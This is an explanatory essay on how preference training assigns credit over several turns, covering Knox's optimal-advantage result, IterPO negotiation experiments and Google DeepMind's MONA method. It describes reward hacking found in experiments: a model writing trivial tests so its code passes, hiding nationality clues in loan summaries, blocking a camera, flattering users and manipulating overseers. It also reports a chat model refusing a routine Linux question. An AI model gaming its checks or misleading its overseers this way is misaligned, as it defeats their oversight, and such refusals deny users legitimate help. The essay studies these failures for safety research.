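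Suppose the people who set the scores give the stepping stone +1 instead of −1, because it leads to the prize. An agent that maximizes its average score will then stay on the stone forever, since going round earns only about 0.21 per step under the new scores. Van Roy's notes include a theorem showing that in this example, mixing even a little future value into the reward leads to the worst possible behaviour if the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. They also mention a 2017 video-game experiment by Christiano and others, in which a system trained on human comparisons climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stalled at the top.

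The altered scores cause no trouble for an agent that looks only one step ahead. On the stepping stone, it compares a score of 1 for staying with 20 for moving on, and it moves on. In the long-horizon case, the algorithm counts the prize twice, because it adds the prize to a +1 that already stands for it. Ending the episode after one action prevents this.

Adding up scores does no harm in the special case where they are exact advantages. Knox and colleagues use the optimal advantage, A*, which compares each action with the best one available and assumes that the agent will act perfectly afterwards. The best action in every situation scores zero and all the others score below zero, so an agent can't gain by walking in circles. The most it can collect from any point onwards is zero, which it gets by taking the best action each time. Knox and colleagues prove that the best policy is then the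 same for any discount factor, including zero.

A similar result holds for advantages measured against the learner's current policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that one algorithm for learning from human feedback converges when the feedback equals this advantage. The proof uses the fact that a policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions in every situation, so later feedback adds nothing on average to the credit for an earlier action.

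Knox and colleagues apply their result to chatbots. They say the decision to train a chatbot for conversation as though each turn were a separate bandit problem is unexplained. If labellers' preferences follow the optimal advantage, however, the decision is justified, because the reward model has learned which reply is best for the conversation as a whole. Training the chatbot to write the highest-scoring reply is then far-sighted even with a discount factor of zero.

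The argument depends on what labellers do, and Knox and colleagues did not test this on chat data. Their experiments used small grid worlds and preferences that a program generated from the optimal advantage. They compared an agent that took the highest-scoring action at each step with one that maximized the sum of learned scores. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the difference matched a prediction based on the total scores of loops, which are paths that return to where they began. If learning errors gave some loop a positive total, the summing agent never finished the task. If every loop had a negative total, it always finished, even when it should have kept going. These results are little evidence about how people label chatbot replies, but they do show that taking the highest-scoring action avoids a bias that summing can introduce.

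### What raters believe about the model

The optimal advantage assumes that the agent will do everything right from the next step onwards. A rater who assumed this about the boiler would probably prefer the request to read the gauge. But if the chatbot is likely to misunderstand the man's third answer and tell him to open the wrong valve, he would be better off with an engineer. To forecast later turns, a rater therefore also has to predict what the model will do.

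*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) proposes that raters judge an action by its advantage under the policy they believe the agent will follow. In one example, a safe action earns nothing, and a risky one leads to a second choice that earns either +10 or −10. If the agent will choose correctly 70% of the time, the risky action is worth +4 on average. At 30%, it is worth −4. Two raters who want the same thing can therefore disagree about the first action because they have different beliefs about how the agent will make the second choice.

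To see whether such beliefs affect real preferences, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. Each pair contained a faster drive that left less room for error and a slower, more cautious one.

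After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 138 participants, 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The result is reasonable evidence that a rater's opinion of an agent can change the rater's preferences, though the study used driving rather than text, and the introductory videos were unusually vivid.

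Dandekar and colleagues also measured how a mistaken belief about an agent's random movement affected its return in a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs. A program labelled the agent's paths using an assumed rate of random movement. When the agent never moved at random, labels based on the correct rate led to an average return of 7.92, while labels based on a rate of 0.5 led to 3.47. When the true rate was 0.5, correct labels led to −7.36 and labels based on a rate of zero led to −8.45, because the agent learned to walk too close to the cliffs. At a true rate of 0.1, however, labels based on a rate of zero did best, with a return of 3.11 against 1.47 for correct labels.

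The most important belief is about the trained model, which no labeller has seen. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about known limitations and showing them recent examples of the agent's behaviour as training goes on. Both measures would also suit Hugh, Arthur's overseer, because they give him better information and still leave him to decide how good the action is.

### Simulated turns and hindsight

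Developers can also generate the later turns, so that raters don't have to imagine them. A second language model plays the user and answers each candidate reply, and the chatbot continues the conversation. Zhang, Knox and Choi used simulated later turns to label clarifying questions, and Liang and colleagues (2025) used simulation to get feedback in hindsight.

Conversations can go in many directions, so one simulation gives a noisy label. A developer might run K simulations after a reply y to a conversation history s and average their results:

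$$\text{label}(s,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G^{(k)}$$

Here G⁽ᵏ⁾ is the total reward in the k-th simulation. If seven of ten simulations of the boiler conversation end with the fault found, the request to read the gauge gets a score of 0.7. This average estimates the Q-function for the current chatbot, with a simulated user in place of a real one.

Simulation can catch mistakes that a forecast would miss. A confident instruction to turn a valve may look excellent until the simulated user replies that his boiler has no such valve. But the simulator's faults also affect the label. If the simulated user follows every instruction without getting confused, long repair procedures will look better than they are. Jiang and colleagues note that user simulators are hard to build and validate, and that many specialised tasks don't have one.

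Developers still have to decide how to score a simulated conversation. Suppose a candidate reply falsely warns the man that his house may burn down tonight unless he does exactly as he is told. The simulated user obeys promptly, and the chatbot finds the fault. A program that checks only whether the boiler works will give this reply a high score. An overseer who reads the whole simulation can give it a low score because the warning was a lie. The overseer is using the simulation as evidence, so the score is still a considered rating of the reply. If the program's result is used as the label instead, the score is a simulated outcome.

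### Labels from logged conversations

Real conversations supply outcomes without a simulator. In an early example, Irvine and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots on signals of user engagement. Such a label can be as simple as whether the user sent another message, and it can be positive even if nobody thinks the reply was good. A useful answer might keep someone talking, but so might a cliffhanger or an error that the user has to ask about again.

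Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed a more general method called Iterative Policy Optimization, or IterPO. It is designed for conversations that have a measurable result at the end, such as a sale. Each round has the following steps:

1. The developers deploy the current policy π and record complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. For each of the model's replies, they add up the rewards that came after it, discounting by γ for every turn of delay.
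3. They train a network to predict this total from the conversation so far and the reply. The network is an estimate of the Q-function for π.
4. They run ordinary single-turn training with that network as the reward model.
5. They deploy the resulting policy and start again.

Suppose a model selling second-hand goods lists an item at $40, and the buyer agrees to pay $32 after the model's fourth reply. The reward is the sale price divided by the listing price, or 0.8, and the earlier replies get no reward of their own. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the fourth reply gets a label of 0.8, the third 0.72, the second about 0.65 and the first about 0.58. If the buyer had not agreed to buy, all four labels would have been zero.

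The fourth step is ordinary single-turn training, so the update doesn't use any of the conversation after the reply. But the score estimates everything that will follow. The network learns from numerical outcomes rather than comparisons, so its scores also share a scale across prompts, unlike those of an ordinary reward model.

### Why one-turn updates improve whole conversations

Jiang and colleagues prove that this procedure optimizes the whole conversation. Their Theorem 3.2 concerns an old policy π and a new policy π′. It assumes that after every possible conversation history s, the new policy's next reply is at least as good on average as the old policy's, judged by the old policy's Q-function:

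$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The theorem then gives V^{π′}(s₀) ≥ V^π(s₀) for every starting point s₀. If using the new policy for one turn and then returning to the old one is at least as good, from any point, as using the old policy throughout, then using the new policy for the entire conversation is also at least as good.

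Replacing the old policy one turn at a time shows why. If the new policy writes the first reply and the old one writes the rest, the expected result is no worse, by assumption. If the new policy then writes the second reply too, the expected result is again no worse, because the assumption covers every history, including those that the new first reply leads to. Repeating this step for each later reply replaces the old policy completely, and the expected result never gets worse. The published proof reaches the same conclusion with an identity that expresses the difference in value between two policies as a weighted sum of advantages.

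In practice, the network will be wrong about some replies, and training won't find the best policy for every history. Jiang and colleagues therefore prove a second version. If the estimated Q-function is never wrong by more than ε, and training falls short of the best possible policy by at most δ for any history, then without a drift penalty

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)\ \ge\ -\frac{\delta+2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

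The right-hand side can't be positive, so this version limits how much worse the new policy can be but doesn't guarantee an improvement. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the Q-function could make the new policy worse by up to 0.2 even if training were otherwise perfect, which is a large loss when the total reward for a sale at the listing price is 1.

Errors are most likely for replies that the old policy rarely wrote, because the log contains few examples of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting more varied data, for example by prompting the model to use random tones and response lengths. The network would then need a more complicated correction, since the log would no longer show how the old policy behaves.

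### Results from six negotiation games

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks. The two simplest are selling an item and splitting a sum of money. The other four are dividing objects, dividing camping supplies, negotiating a job offer, and agreeing the terms of a joint project. Both negotiators were language models that started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Training ran for four rounds, each with 400 conversations drawn from 100 scenarios. The researchers then took the version of each policy that had done best on the training scenarios, tested it on 100 new scenarios per task, and averaged the results over three runs.

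The most informative comparison is with a baseline that used the same optimizer but set γ to zero. Its training also treated every reply as a separate problem. Rewards came only at the end of a negotiation, so a reply could be rewarded only if the deal closed immediately after it. The scores below are discounted returns and aren't comparable across tasks.

| Task | Before training | One-turn rewards (γ = 0) | IterPO |
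|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing objects | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

IterPO scored highest of all the methods in five of the six tasks. The exception was camping supplies, where a method that learned from whether each conversation had ended in agreement reached 0.54. IterPO's lead over the one-turn baseline was clearest in dividing objects and in the joint project. The two scored almost the same in selling an item, perhaps because a single price leaves little to plan. With three runs per method and a simulated partner, the smaller differences don't mean much.

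The trained models reached agreement in fewer turns, which automatically raises a discounted return, but their final deals also improved in all six tasks. When dividing objects and negotiating job offers, they revealed less about their own priorities and made more use of what the other side had revealed. They also learned to concede minor points to gain on major ones. Training on single replies produced these tactics, though nobody had rated or requested them, because such replies tended to come before better deals.

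### Where the approval-directed description stops fitting

Arthur is still approval-directed under far-sighted approval, because the overseer still considers one action and decides how good it is. Looking ahead instead of rating the text changes only his reasons for the rating. He may rely on a forecast, but he can also mark the action down for how it would bring about the result. If he thinks the false warning about the fire would work but still objects to it, he gives it a low score.

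If the score comes from logged outcomes, the false warning scores highly when it tends to lead to working boilers. Scoring this way breaks the second of the five conditions for approval-direction, that the score is the overseer's considered rating of the action. People still choose which outcome to measure, as a designer does when giving a machine a goal. In Christiano's chess example, labels computed from the results of games would favour a winning queen sacrifice even if Hugh could never understand why it works.

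The third condition, that later ratings carry no weight, can also fail. Suppose users rate a chatbot after every turn, and the developers use IterPO to predict the sum of the ratings still to come. Each update uses one reply and one score, so the training code has no term for the next turn, but the score includes all the later ratings. A first reply that lowers the user's expectations, and so makes the next four ratings more generous, gets a higher score as a result. The fourth condition excludes this kind of influence over later ratings.

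Developers can use simulated turns or logs either to inform an overseer's judgement or to replace it. An overseer might learn from logs that asking about the gauge led to a repair 70% of the time, and consider this when rating the reply, but his judgement would still determine the score. Training is no longer approval-directed when the outcome determines the score instead, even if the discount factor, episode length and training algorithm stay the same.

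## What withholding credit for later steps prevents

Suppose a company trains an AI system on long tasks and scores every step. If each step also earns credit for the scores that follow, the system can gain by using an early step to make high scores easier to get later. It might talk its supervisor into relaxing a standard, or set up a check it already knows how to pass, and each step may look harmless on its own.

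Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward for behaviour that its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms in *MONA*. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward on its own. In multi-step reward hacking, the high total reward depends on at least two steps that only work together. They expect the second form to be harder to catch because there are many more sequences than single actions, an early step can weaken the checks on a later one, and a long sequence can lead into situations that people don't understand well enough to judge.

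The remedy developed at Google DeepMind is a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It gives each step credit only for its own score, as single-turn preference training does, but applies this rule to tasks with several steps.

### One step of reward, plus approval

Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds up later rewards, MONA uses an overseer's forecast. In state s, the ideal policy picks

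$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\ \big[r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\big]$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, which usually measures what the action achieved immediately, and rᴬ is the overseer's far-sighted approval of the action. When a coding assistant proposes a plan, it has not finished anything yet, so rᴵ is 0. A reviewer who likes the plan might set rᴬ to 0.7, which is all the credit the plan ever gets.

If rᴵ is zero, or if the overseer gives one rating that covers both terms, the formula has the same form as Arthur's rule. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a single mechanism will often supply both terms in practice. They cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as an earlier proposal with a similar aim.

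*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains why the method needs both a short horizon and an approval signal. An agent with a short horizon can still stumble on a hack that immediately earns the task's own reward, and an agent trained on approval can gradually game that signal if it plans over many steps.

To train a language model this way, developers let it work through the whole task, cut the record into one-step episodes, add the approval to each, and run the usual updates. This resembles splitting a conversation into separate training examples, except that the model's own earlier actions produced every situation it faces.

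Under this method, the overseer may take as long as she likes to forecast an action's results, and could even commission a research project, but her rating must not depend on observing what the action led to.

### What the theorem proves

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper compares the incentives of the two kinds of agent. It uses a causal influence diagram, a chart in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts towards its objective.

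In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the present state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the task. Each state produces a reward, and the action gets credit for all of them, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. In MONA, later states still produce rewards, but the action gets credit only for the immediate reward and the approval, which it affects through the present state. The agent therefore has an incentive to control its present state and rating, but not later ones.

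Withholding credit for later steps amounts to a formal version of the fourth condition for approval-direction, that the agent does not act to change how the overseer gives later ratings. It does not protect the present rating. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that its action will turn out well.

The result also depends on the diagram having no arrow from later events to approval of the current action. If the overseer waits to see what happens before rating the action, that arrow exists, and the agent again has an incentive to control what happens next.

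The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a MONA agent will never carry out a multi-step hack. The first step of a hack may score well for some unrelated reason, and the agent may then find the second step worth taking too. Looking further ahead doesn't reliably help an agent get more reward. David Lindner, one of MONA's lead developers, gave an example like this one in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety research podcast. One path gives rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path for the +1 and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. Because cases like this exist, the team could not prove that a shorter horizon rules out a particular class of hacks.

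### A model that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with its expected output, and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers did not instruct the fixed copy to check whether the tests covered the problem. They told the model being trained to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve with training.

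The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose a thorough set of tests scores 1.0, and the model's program passes 60% of them. The total reward is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. A weak set that scores 0.5 but almost any program can pass gives 0.05 + 1.0 = 1.05. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the weak tests because the test-writing step is also rewarded for the program's score. MONA trains the test-writing step on the test score alone, so it favours the thorough tests.

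The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test supplied the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and the model's program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward, as expected, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither model saw in training.

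Both methods used the same scores, so the difference came from how training assigned credit. Filan asked why the model trained with MONA hadn't also learned to write easy tests, since ten copies of a correct test are all correct. Lindner replied that the rater probably scored fuller tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. Withholding credit removed the incentive to write easy tests, but only the rater's scores could discourage them. With a rater that scored only correctness, which the team had not tried, MONA would not have taught the model to write easy tests, but it would not have trained a model out of writing them either.

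In another two-step task, a model summarized loan applications and then decided them using only its own summaries. The applicant's nationality was a useful clue in the data, but the developers wanted the model to ignore it and penalized any mention of it. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to pass the clue through its summaries unnoticed. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as a model could without that information.

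Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled on none, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Boxes and a camera

The most controlled experiment used a small grid containing an agent, two boxes and a hole. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole, so the designers expect the agent to push in one box and stop. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first, earning almost two points instead of almost one.

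This setting let Farquhar and colleagues choose how many steps the agent looked ahead, from 1 to 50. To calculate approval, they computed a well-behaved policy that pushes in only one box, then rated each action by how well that policy would do from the resulting position. Blocking the camera doesn't help a policy that will stop after one box, so the action earned no extra approval.

With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this hack took few steps and eventually from all of them. The hack appeared once the horizon was long enough for blocking the camera to get credit for the second point.

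The researchers then added random errors to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. A very short-sighted agent now often failed at the task and needed a longer horizon to make up for the bad advice. The agent still did the task without hacking within a range of horizons, which Lindner recalled as roughly five to fifteen steps for a noisy overseer. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

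However, random errors are a mild test. Filan pointed out that people's mistakes have a pattern, and Lindner agreed that a systematic bias could cause more trouble if it favoured the first steps of a hack.

Another run started with a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA training replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. So, at least in this grid, MONA can remove a learned hack as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

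### Approval that depends on outcomes

One way to improve an overseer's forecasts is to play out the rest of the task, which Farquhar and colleagues tried on the loan task. After the model wrote a summary, a copy of the model that training never changed made the loan decision. The researchers used the result as approval for the summary, but still optimized over only one step.

Multi-step hacking came back. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later self, but it learned to put disguised clues in its summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account. These summaries earned high approval because approval now measured how well a summary worked rather than how good it seemed to an overseer.

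The MONA paper arranges possible sources of approval in rough order of safety, from the safest to the least safe.

| Source of the approval | Effect |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | Very safe, but limits the agent to plans she could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Rewards steps only if she can see why they help |
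| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Traders may foresee that a hack will pay and raise its rating without mentioning the hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack by accident |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Almost the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The overseer uses the actual final result | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

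Iterative Policy Optimization, which learns its scores from logged conversations, belongs near the bottom of the table. Liang and colleagues' work on hindsight feedback belongs there too, and it shows that the table's order involves a trade-off. Liang and colleagues showed overseers simulated consequences to stop them rewarding replies that merely sounded good. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this may help against single-step hacking but warn that it allows multi-step hacking. They prefer to exclude outcomes from the approval and deal with flattery by other means.

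### Flattery and other hacks in one step

Withholding credit for later turns does not prevent flattery, because flattery can earn approval within a single turn. If a user shares a weak business plan and the chatbot calls it brilliant, the user may rate the reply highly straight away. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that MONA cannot solve this problem.

The coding task also had a single-step hack. In the second step, the model could write a program that recognized each test input and printed the expected output without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened and that the penalty for long programs limited it.

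The case for MONA therefore assumes that single-step hacks are easier to detect and fix. This is plausible for small steps, but a step can be any size. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If a step is larger, a one-step method can train the model to exploit the overseer's mistakes in evaluating it.

Withholding credit for later steps can also reduce performance. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and in their second game it played a move that baffled expert observers but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned that move, because the foresight behind it surprised people. Filan was less sure. He noted that the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and he and Lindner thought that a group of strong players debating it might have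 approved. MONA can outperform its overseer because judging a good idea is easier than having one. But its developers don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think the risks are too small to justify the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, also mentions this loss and adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

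### Where single-turn preference training differs

Lindner told Filan that RLHF as people usually do it is "kind of MONA already", because it optimizes one response at a time. This is a fair description of the optimizer, but preference training lacks two other features of MONA.

Single-turn preference training has no multi-step environment. If a reply asks the user to trust the chatbot from now on, no later turn follows in which that trust could increase approval. The model has no multi-step hack to learn and there is no later credit to withhold, so a successful run is not evidence that withholding credit prevented anything.

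The comparison with MONA becomes useful when developers train on whole conversations. If they credited each reply only with its own rating, they would be doing what MONA does, and would remove the reward for making the user easier to please later.

Preference training also lacks MONA's rule against basing approval on observed consequences. As in the boiler example, it runs the same way whether approval is based on forecasts or logged outcomes. In the loan experiment with the frozen model, the optimizer was as short-sighted as any in preference training and still learned a hack from outcome-based scores. MONA-style protection requires both a short-sighted optimizer and approval that isn't based on observed consequences, and single-turn preference training supplies only the optimizer.

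### Turning approval into reward

In 2020, Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI safety, argued that even the full combination has little to offer. He considered an approval function M(s, a), which scores action a in state s without waiting to see how the rest of the task goes. He showed that any such function is also the optimal Q-function of some reward:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\,\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

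where s′ is the state that follows. The optimal Q-function of any reward equals the present reward plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next state. Ngo put M in place of the Q-function and solved for the reward.

Suppose an overseer rates a reply 0.8, the best possible reply to the next message would get 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The formula gives the first reply a reward of 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. A far-sighted agent adds the discounted value of the next reply, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which brings the total back to 0.8. The same is true for every action, so a far-sighted agent trained on R and a one-step agent trained on M would ideally make the same choices.

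The resulting reward can be very odd. In the earlier example of the tenant who asks about her notice period, the guess was rated 0.8 and led to a best next rating of 0.3. The clarifying question was rated 0.6 and led to 0.9. With γ at 0.9, the formula gives the guess a reward of 0.53 and the question −0.21. It penalizes the question for the high rating that follows it, which cancels the far-sighted agent's reason to prefer the question.

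The equivalence shows that a one-step objective places no limit on the behaviour it can favour. If the approval equals the Q-function of a flawed reward, one-step training will favour the same hacks as long-horizon training on that reward. The MONA paper also proves that if the approval perfectly forecasts the best achievable later reward, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the task's reward. In the camera grid, that optimal policy blocks the camera. The researchers avoided this by basing the approval on a policy that never blocks the camera.

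But the equivalence doesn't show that the two methods are equally risky in practice. The formula derives a reward from a finished approval function, and a designer would be unlikely to write that reward down directly. The formula also works for any scores, as another participant in the 2020 discussion pointed out. Random scores for actions would also be the Q-function of some reward, but nobody would conclude that random behaviour is as dangerous as the pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Ngo himself said that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the training process. A long-horizon agent would have reason to seek out situations where it could inflate its later rewards, but a one-step agent would not.

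### The first paragraph of a novel

Ngo thought an AI could still manipulate an overseer through her own predictions. He imagined an AI writing a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, with each paragraph too short to manipulate anyone. The AI plans a good novel that also contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the ones that would follow. If her prediction is detailed enough, it includes the propaganda, which sways her slightly. She then rates the first paragraph a little higher, and training reinforces the plan to manipulate her.

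The overseer might predict the rest only vaguely and so escape the propaganda. Ngo replied that a vague prediction would also be too weak to train a capable agent. For example, an AI that builds a rocket has to make particular nuts and bolts long before anyone assembles them, and the overseer can't reward the right bolts unless she can foresee what they are for.

This dilemma is strongest when the only way to judge a step is to work out everything that follows. An editor can tell that an opening paragraph is dull without imagining the later chapters. She can also approve an outline in stages, then judge each paragraph by whether it serves its purpose in the outline. Ngo doubted that such judgements could train an agent to find strategies the overseer had not thought of.

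The handicap he saw in one-step training is real. If an agent sends an email, a one-step overseer has to judge the email immediately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, she can wait for the reply, base the reward on it, and let the algorithm pass credit back to the email. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, suggested that she could also watch the whole task before rating each action separately. Ngo replied that this would bring the manipulation back, because if a series of actions tricked her into admiring the final result, she would rate them all highly. The frozen-model experiment supports Ngo on this point.

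### Small errors in approval and in reward

Shah's main defence of one-step training was that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. He mentioned a boat-racing game in which an AI drove in circles to collect points, and argued that a person rating each move would not have approved of the circling.

Suppose a reward function scores a pointless action 0.1 too high, and an agent can repeat the action forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the errors add up to 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + ... = 1. Suppose instead that an overseer's approval of the same action is 0.1 too high. A one-step agent counts that error only once, so it takes the action only if the best alternative is less than 0.1 better.

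This difference remains under Ngo's formula. If the pointless action leads back to the same state and is rated highest there, the formula turns the 0.1 error in approval into a reward error of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the action is repeated forever, the discounted errors add up to 0.1 again. The formula converts approval functions into rewards exactly, but an ordinary mistake in approval becomes a much smaller mistake in reward than a designer might make by hand.

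The argument works less well for errors that recur across many actions. Ngo described an overseer who approves of whatever she expects to lead to more berries. She would approve of steps that gave the agent more power, since power helps it gather berries. Shah answered that the overseer would object when she saw the agent trying to take over. Ngo replied that a designer who could notice this equally well could penalize it in the reward.

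Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that their disagreement came down to whether people can rate an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they usually can, because most human judgement relies on habits and rules of thumb. He conceded that an overseer less capable than the agent would probably have to look at consequences. Shah's view seems right much of the time for short chatbot replies, since a labeller can mark down an insult or an invented quotation without predicting the rest of the conversation. Ngo's view that raters need to estimate consequences is more persuasive for a long business negotiation.

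### What training reinforces along the way

In the 2025 interview, Filan asked Lindner about Ngo's example of the novel. Lindner accepted that a manipulative plan could score highest even under one-step training. But he said that training starts from the current model and reinforces small changes that raise the score, rather than jumping to the highest-scoring policy, and that the first steps of a hack usually look strange or useless to an overseer. He said Ngo's example starts with a model that is already planning to deceive.

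Filan responded with a story, which he admitted was unrealistic, about an AI that makes chemicals. By accident, one of the chemicals is slightly intoxicating. The overseer imagines using it, foresees that she will feel good and give it a thumbs-up, and therefore approves of it now. Training then favours a slightly stronger version, and so on, with no plan at any stage. Lindner did not object to the logic but questioned how often this would happen. He thought the overseer's forecast was letting the later reward influence her approval.

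His reply is therefore a claim about likelihood, and it holds only if approval doesn't rise as the model moves towards a hack. The coding and camera results fit this claim because the raters there had no reason to favour the first half of the hack. In the frozen-model experiment, approval did rise, and small local improvements were enough to produce the hack.

Filan described the dangerous case as a middle zone of knowledge, where an overseer foresees a hack's good result but misses the bad means of getting it. An overseer who can't foresee the result has no reason to approve the hack's first step, and one who foresees it and understands how it comes about will reject that step. Lindner thought the middle case was rare when a person imagines the future for herself and more likely when she uses something like a prediction market. It may be less rare among people who rate chatbots. A labeller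 is in this position if she correctly predicts that a reply will leave the user happy but doesn't notice that it works by flattery.

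## A learned reward model in place of the overseer

The second condition for approval-direction is that an action's score is the overseer's considered rating of it. In preference training, a neural network produces the score. Arthur also relies on predicted ratings, and in one version of the design it learns to predict them from examples of Hugh's ratings, so scoring with a network does not by itself break the condition.

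Some prediction of the overseer's ratings is probably unavoidable. Byrnes (2026) points out in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that even one person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, so people could never inspect every plan of a capable agent. A learned substitute has to do most of the rating, and Byrnes asks what happens when its ratings differ from the person's. For a reward model, the consequences depend on what its labels contain, how far it has to extrapolate from them, whether anyone corrects it during training, and how strongly training selects for its mistakes.

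### What comparisons can identify

Because a reward model's scores for each prompt include an unknown constant, they don't show whether any reply to that prompt is good. Suppose Hugh would rate two replies to one prompt 0.95 and 0.90, and two replies to another prompt 0.10 and 0.05. If labellers preferred the first reply equally often in both cases, the reward model would learn the same gap between the scores in each pair. A developer could tell from Hugh's ratings, but not from the reward model's scores, that both replies to the second prompt were bad.

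Comparisons also merge people who disagree. If a share p of labellers prefer reply A to reply B, the Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices best when

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a user asks about a painkiller. Reply A is friendly and brief, while reply B is drier but warns that the drug is dangerous with alcohol. Sixty of a hundred labellers slightly prefer A for its tone, and forty choose B because they think leaving out the warning is a serious mistake. The fitted reward gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of A. The gap would be the same if all hundred found the replies almost equal and each had a 60% chance of picking A. Hugh would probably choose B after hearing both groups' reasons, but the labels don't record them.

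Labellers can disagree in ways that a single score per reply can't represent. If three equal groups of labellers rank three replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of all labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit to this cycle gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models predict new human choices correctly 60% to 75% of the time at best. The errors could come from disagreement between raters, careless labels or a weak network, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate these causes. Disagreement probably causes some of the errors in some fields. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language model responses, even with a shared scoring guide.

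### Responses that nobody rated

Christiano wanted Arthur to predict what Hugh would say after a few hours of thought. A reward model learns to predict the choices that labellers actually made, including hasty ones. If labellers tend to miss invented quotations on a quick reading, a reward model that predicts their choices more accurately will reproduce that error more faithfully.

The network must also score responses unlike any that labellers compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If the longer answer is always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and then give a higher score to an answer ten times longer than anybody wants. Lambert and Calandra mention a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop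 a program. They suggest that reward models score features such as safety warnings too highly, and that training then exploits this.

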